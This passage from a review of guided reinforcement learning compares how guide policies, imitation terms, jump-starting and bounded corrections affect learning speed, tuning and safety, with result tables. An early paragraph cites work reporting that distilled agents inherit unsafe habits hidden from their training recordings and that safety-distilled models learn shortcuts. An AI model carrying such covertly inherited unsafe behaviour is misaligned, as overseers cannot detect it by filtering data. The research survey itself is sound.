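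The closest measurements in the guidance experiments come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In the web-search experiments, the score was 62.2 with reward alone, 62.3 with the list of actions, and 57.0 after copying. Li and colleagues also found that scores fell more with GPT-5's repairs than with the model's own. Learning from another model's text seems to lower scores on this test, but truthfulness is only a small part of safety.

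*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) tested safety more directly, using five sets of adversarial prompts. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety, whereas supervised fine-tuning typically weakens safety even when the training data is harmless. This result concerns learning from reward, so it does not show that adding a guide is safe. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that models trained on another agent's recorded actions can inherit unsafe habits that never appear explicitly in the recordings, so filtering the recordings may not be enough to prevent this.

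Guidance meant to make a model safer can also fail. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) examines a model guided by a copy of itself that sees extra information. The model can pick up shortcuts from that information without learning the reasoning behind the guide's answers. Even without such shortcuts, this kind of safety training can collapse because it steers the model away from unsafe answers but not towards better ones, which also damages how the model expresses itself. The paper proposes recalibrating the guide first and then giving it general written principles.

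## How do the methods compare in the same tests?

Most experiments in this field compare one new method with a few others, using tasks and guides that the new method's designers chose. Ranking methods fairly requires testing several of them on the same tasks with the same guides. Four studies did this in simulation, and their results differ on which method is best.

### How much the safety tasks matter

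Daoudi and colleagues scored each method by its average return over the whole of training, as a fraction of the best return any agent reached, so early returns count as much as late ones. Across six tasks, bounded corrections to the guide's action averaged 0.8, strict guidance 0.57, the imitation penalty 0.43 and an unguided agent 0.32.

Those averages combine two very different groups of tasks. The guide was there to speed up learning in three tasks and to prevent crashes in the other three.

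| Method | Learning tasks | Safety tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded correction | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Strict guidance | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Imitation penalty | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| No guide | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Bounded corrections beat the penalty by 0.07 on the learning tasks and by 0.66 on the safety tasks, so about nine-tenths of the overall gap comes from the safety tasks. Those tasks also account for about three-quarters of bounded corrections' lead over the unguided agent. Only their lead over strict guidance is larger on the learning tasks.

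The safety scores depend partly on the arbitrary 1,000-point deduction for each violation. A smaller deduction would probably have narrowed the gap without making any agent safer. The scores also don't reflect how easy each method is to tune, because Daoudi and colleagues searched over settings and compared the best version of each method.

On the point-to-target task, guidance brought no gain over the whole run, and strict guidance scored 0.63, below the unguided agent's 0.72. This may be due more to the choice of guide than to the task. The guide had learned to reach a target almost seven times as wide, so it could bring the point close but couldn't help with the precise final approach. Affinita and colleagues used a version of the same task with a different guide and learning algorithm. Their learner with an imitation term needed 0.9 million steps to reach a standard that plain PPO reached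 after 3.3 million, and it finished with a higher return, 873 against 751.

### Fast learning and good final returns

Affinita and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eight training methods on 34 tasks. Every method used the same PPO learner and had 20 million steps. For each task, they measured how soon each method reached 75% of the best final return that any method achieved.

The table gives median steps in millions, counting a run that never reached the bar as 20 million. Returns are each method's final return divided by the best method's, then averaged.

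| Method | Steps, all tasks | Return, all tasks | Steps, 9 mazes | Return, 9 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned guide share | 5.1 | 0.958 | 7.8 | 0.960 |
| Jump-starting | 5.8 | 0.889 | 7.9 | 0.835 |
| Cloning, then PPO | 6.0 | 0.834 | 4.3 | 0.649 |
| Guide share falling over 1 million steps | 7.0 | 0.823 | 8.7 | 0.771 |
| Over 2.5 million | 6.6 | 0.849 | 9.1 | 0.906 |
| Over 5 million | 8.7 | 0.860 | 12.4 | 0.907 |
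| Kickstarting | 10.1 | 0.789 | 16.7 | 0.775 |
| PPO alone | 11.9 | 0.665 | 20.0 | 0.336 |

The learned share, the group's own method, did best overall. It was the fastest on 16 of the 25 control tasks, where it typically reached the performance threshold about 2.5 times as fast as PPO.

In the mazes, cloning the guide first was much faster, with a median of 4.3 million steps. It reached the bar first in five of the nine mazes, but it never reached the goal in the two largest mazes that require finding a key, and it scored only 0.09 in one whose layout changes between episodes. This is probably because recorded crossings cover only a small part of a large maze, and if the clone gets lost and never reaches the goal, PPO has no reward to learn from. The median doesn't reflect these failures because it doesn't depend on how badly the method did in its worst three mazes.

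The learned share did less well in some tests. It never reached the threshold in the lava maze, where its guide was very poor. Jump-starting was better at making a simulated humanoid walk, with a return of 950 against the learned share's 768. On seven of the 25 control tasks, the learned share finished below PPO alone. Six of those gaps were under 8%, but on one pole-balancing task it scored 661 and PPO scored 754. On that task and two others, the learner finished below its own guide.

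Kickstarting may have ranked low partly because of its settings. Its imitation weight was set to fade over half of training, although a search across four parallel learners could adjust the weight. In the original kickstarting experiments, the best schedules ended after a tenth or a fifth of training, and longer ones gave lower final scores. Affinita and colleagues tested several values of their own method's main setting on the same control tasks, but they describe no comparable search for the other methods.

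### Why a direct push works better than a bonus

In their cyber-defence experiments, Tholl and colleagues compared four ways of guiding a PPO agent, with ten runs of 500 episodes for each.

The imitation term worked best. At first the agent's policy learned only from the guide's recommendations. The weight on reward then rose in steps until the guidance ended after about 32 episodes. The agent matched the guide by about episode 20, while an unguided agent took until about episode 110. Action masking gave the highest rewards at the start, but its rewards dropped at handover.

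The other two techniques had no visible benefit. One added 2.5 to the reward when the agent chose the recommended action, and 1 when it chose a different action on the recommended computer. The other gave the agent the recommendation as an extra input, in one of three formats. Tholl and colleagues checked how strongly this input affected the agent's choices and found no sign that the agent had learned to follow the recommendation.

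This is probably because an imitation term raises the probability of the recommended action even if the agent has never tried it. A bonus has an effect only after the agent happens to choose that action. If the agent picks among 50 actions with equal probability, that happens about once every 50 steps. An extra input is even less direct, because the agent has to learn from rewards what the input means. Changing the reward also gave disappointing results in experiments by Daoudi and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues.

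The fivefold speed-up in cyber defence has two limits. First, the unguided agent caught up by about episode 180, and all methods had similar rewards by the end. Second, the guide was itself an agent that had already trained for 100 episodes. With the guided agent's 20, the total is 120, slightly more than the 110 that the unguided agent needed, so the technique saves training only if a guide already exists.

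The imitation term came first in the cyber-defence study, but Daoudi and colleagues ranked it below both methods that let the guide act, and kickstarting was slower than every other guided method in the 34-task comparison. The length of the guidance may explain some of this disagreement, since it lasted for about 6% of training in the cyber-defence study and up to half in the 34-task study. The tasks matter too, because early mistakes that are tolerable for a defender in a simulation would count as crashes in a safety task.

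### Equal tuning and worse guides

Berthelot and colleagues gave every method the same tuning budget, 30 trials per task, and then trained each one 50 or 100 times with its best settings. All the guides were engineered controllers. The tasks were flying an aircraft in a circle, controlling the levels in four connected tanks, heating a glass furnace, and making a simulated cheetah run.

"Guide first" lets the guide act alone at the start of training, and the learner then trains without it. EDGE, the group's own method, lets the guide act with a probability that depends on how the critic rates the guide's action and the learner's, with uncertain ratings lowered.

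| Task | Guide alone | No guide | Bounded correction | Guide first | Jump-starting | IBRL | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 4,766 | −6,099 | 3,211 | 9,651 | 9,291 | 9,536 | 9,409 |
| Tanks | 246 | 243.1 | 250.4 | 237.2 | 239.0 | 239.4 | 242.7 |
| Furnace | 4,315 | 5,406 | 5,424 | 5,409 | 5,405 | 5,413 | 5,416 |
| Cheetah | 291 | 666.9 | 738.8 | 773.5 | 817.5 | 813.5 | 751.2 |

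No method was best on every task. Guidance made an enormous difference for the aircraft, where the unguided learner did very badly, and a moderate one for the cheetah. It hardly mattered for the tanks and the furnace. The paper's summary says that no method beat the guide on either of those tasks, but in its own figures every learner, including the one that learned from reward alone, scored more than 1,000 points above the furnace's guide.

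Bounded corrections had the best score on the tanks and the furnace but the worst of any guided method on the other two tasks. This looks very different from what Daoudi and colleagues got with a similar method, but their agent corrected the guide only where the guide was confident and acted freely elsewhere, whereas here the guide influenced every step. The aircraft's controller was structurally unable to properly follow a direction that kept changing, and the correction was too small to fix this.

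Berthelot and colleagues then repeated the training with badly tuned guides, in shorter runs of 300,000 steps. "Guide first", which had the best score with the original aircraft controller, fell to −6,590. EDGE scored −4,745, compared with about 6,230 with the original guide in runs of the same length. They recommend EDGE or jump-starting when the guide may be badly tuned, but these results show only that EDGE fails less badly than "guide first". The ranking changed again when they disturbed the trained agent with a constant error in the guide's actions or noise in the observations, and only the bounded correction kept a positive return on the aircraft task.

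Berthelot and colleagues turned these results into a rule for choosing a method. It recommends bounded corrections if the guide's return is at least 90% of what an unguided learner would reach, and IBRL or jump-starting if it is less than 60% and episodes can't end early in failure. If episodes can end that way, as when the aircraft crashes, it recommends jump-starting or EDGE. The rule comes from the same four tasks that it explains, so it still needs testing on new ones. It also requires an estimate of the unguided return. Berthelot and colleagues suggest getting one from a short pilot run without the guide, but an engineer with a fragile machine would want to avoid such a run. In that case, they suggest assuming that the guide is weak.

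### The methods against the four tests

The table below compares the main methods on the four tests. It draws on the four comparisons and a few other experiments that fill gaps. "Untested" means these studies contain no direct measurement.

| Method | Good start | Ease of tuning | Recovery from a bad guide | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict guidance | Daoudi and colleagues: safe from the first episode | Daoudi and colleagues: violations if the guide takes over too late | Daoudi and colleagues: no improvement where the guide acts | Daoudi and colleagues: no violations in training |
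| Bounded correction | Berthelot and colleagues: matches a strong guide at once | Daoudi and colleagues: similar results over a range of bounds | Berthelot and colleagues: 3,211 on a task where rivals passed 9,000 | Daoudi and colleagues: no violations if the bound is small |
| Imitation term with a preset weight | Tholl and colleagues: guide's level by episode 20 | Daoudi and colleagues: some schedules worse than no guide | Affinita and colleagues: 4% success with a guide that always fails | Daoudi and colleagues: violations at most weights |
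| Reward bonus | Tholl and colleagues: no gain | Tholl and colleagues: neither of two schedules helped | Untested | Daoudi and colleagues: poor returns on the one safety task tried |
| Action masking | Tholl and colleagues: highest early rewards | Tholl and colleagues: drop at handover depends on the mask | Untested | Untested |
| Jump-starting | Affinita and colleagues: bar after 5.8 million steps, against 11.9 million for PPO | Uchendu and colleagues: scores from 47 to 80 across nine settings | Affinita and colleagues: 28% success with a guide that always fails | Untested |
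| Cloning, then PPO | Affinita and colleagues: fastest in five of nine mazes | Untested | Affinita and colleagues: no success with a guide that always fails | Untested |
| Choice by the critic (IBRL, EDGE) | Berthelot and colleagues: slow to match a strong guide | Berthelot and colleagues: best EDGE settings differ 30- to 50-fold between tasks | Berthelot and colleagues: about twice the return of a weak guide | Untested |
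| TGRL | Untested | Shenfeld and colleagues: same settings for every task | Shenfeld and colleagues: 65% and 100% success with guides that succeed 40% of the time | Untested |
| Learned guide share | Affinita and colleagues: bar after 5.1 million steps | Affinita and colleagues: two settings changed for the mazes | Affinita and colleagues: 98.5% success with a guide that always fails | Untested |
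| Takeovers (EGPO) | Peng and colleagues: few collisions early in training | Peng and colleagues: worse results with a high takeover threshold | Peng and colleagues: weaker guides give weaker learners | Peng and colleagues: almost no collisions in training, 0.56 per trip afterwards |

Six of the eleven methods have no safety test, including both that adjust the guidance automatically. The results for starting well are also uneven. The number of steps needed to reach a performance threshold measures how fast the learner improves, so a method can do well on this measure even if its first hundred episodes would wreck a real machine.

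### How far to trust the scores

In three of the four comparisons, the researchers included a method they had designed themselves, and in two of those it had the best overall score. In the third, by Berthelot and colleagues, the researchers' own method did not score best on any of their four tasks, which makes their ranking easier to believe.

The number of runs also affects which differences are credible. On the tank task, returns varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 10, and IBRL finished about 4 points below the unguided learner. With five runs per method, the standard error of such a difference is 10·√(2/5) ≈ 6.3, which is larger than the difference. With 50 runs, it falls to 2. Daoudi et al. and Affinita et al. used five runs per task, so their large gaps are credible, but small differences on single tasks may be due to chance.

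Scores from different studies can't be combined into one ranking. A score of 0.8 from Daoudi and colleagues measures performance over the whole of training, while 0.958 from Affinita and colleagues measures final returns. Each score is also relative to the best result in its own study, so adding a stronger method would lower every other score in that study.

All four comparisons took place in simulation, where a crash does no damage and the motors usually carry out commands exactly. On a real machine, performance may drop more for methods that rely on the guide to correct mistakes than for others. In the walking experiments of Daneshmand and colleagues, noisy motors increased falls tenfold.

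The guides may be the least realistic part of these tests. Daoudi and colleagues used half-trained learners as guides in their three learning tasks. Tholl and colleagues also used half-trained learners, as did Affinita and colleagues for many control tasks. Such a guide makes mistakes that more training would correct, and its network resembles the learner's, which probably makes it easy to copy. An engineered controller may have a fault that small adjustments can't remove. Cloning followed by PPO averaged 0.90 of the best return on the control tasks, where the guides were trained networks, and 0.65 in the mazes, where the guide was a planner with added noise. The mazes differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the type of guide matters.
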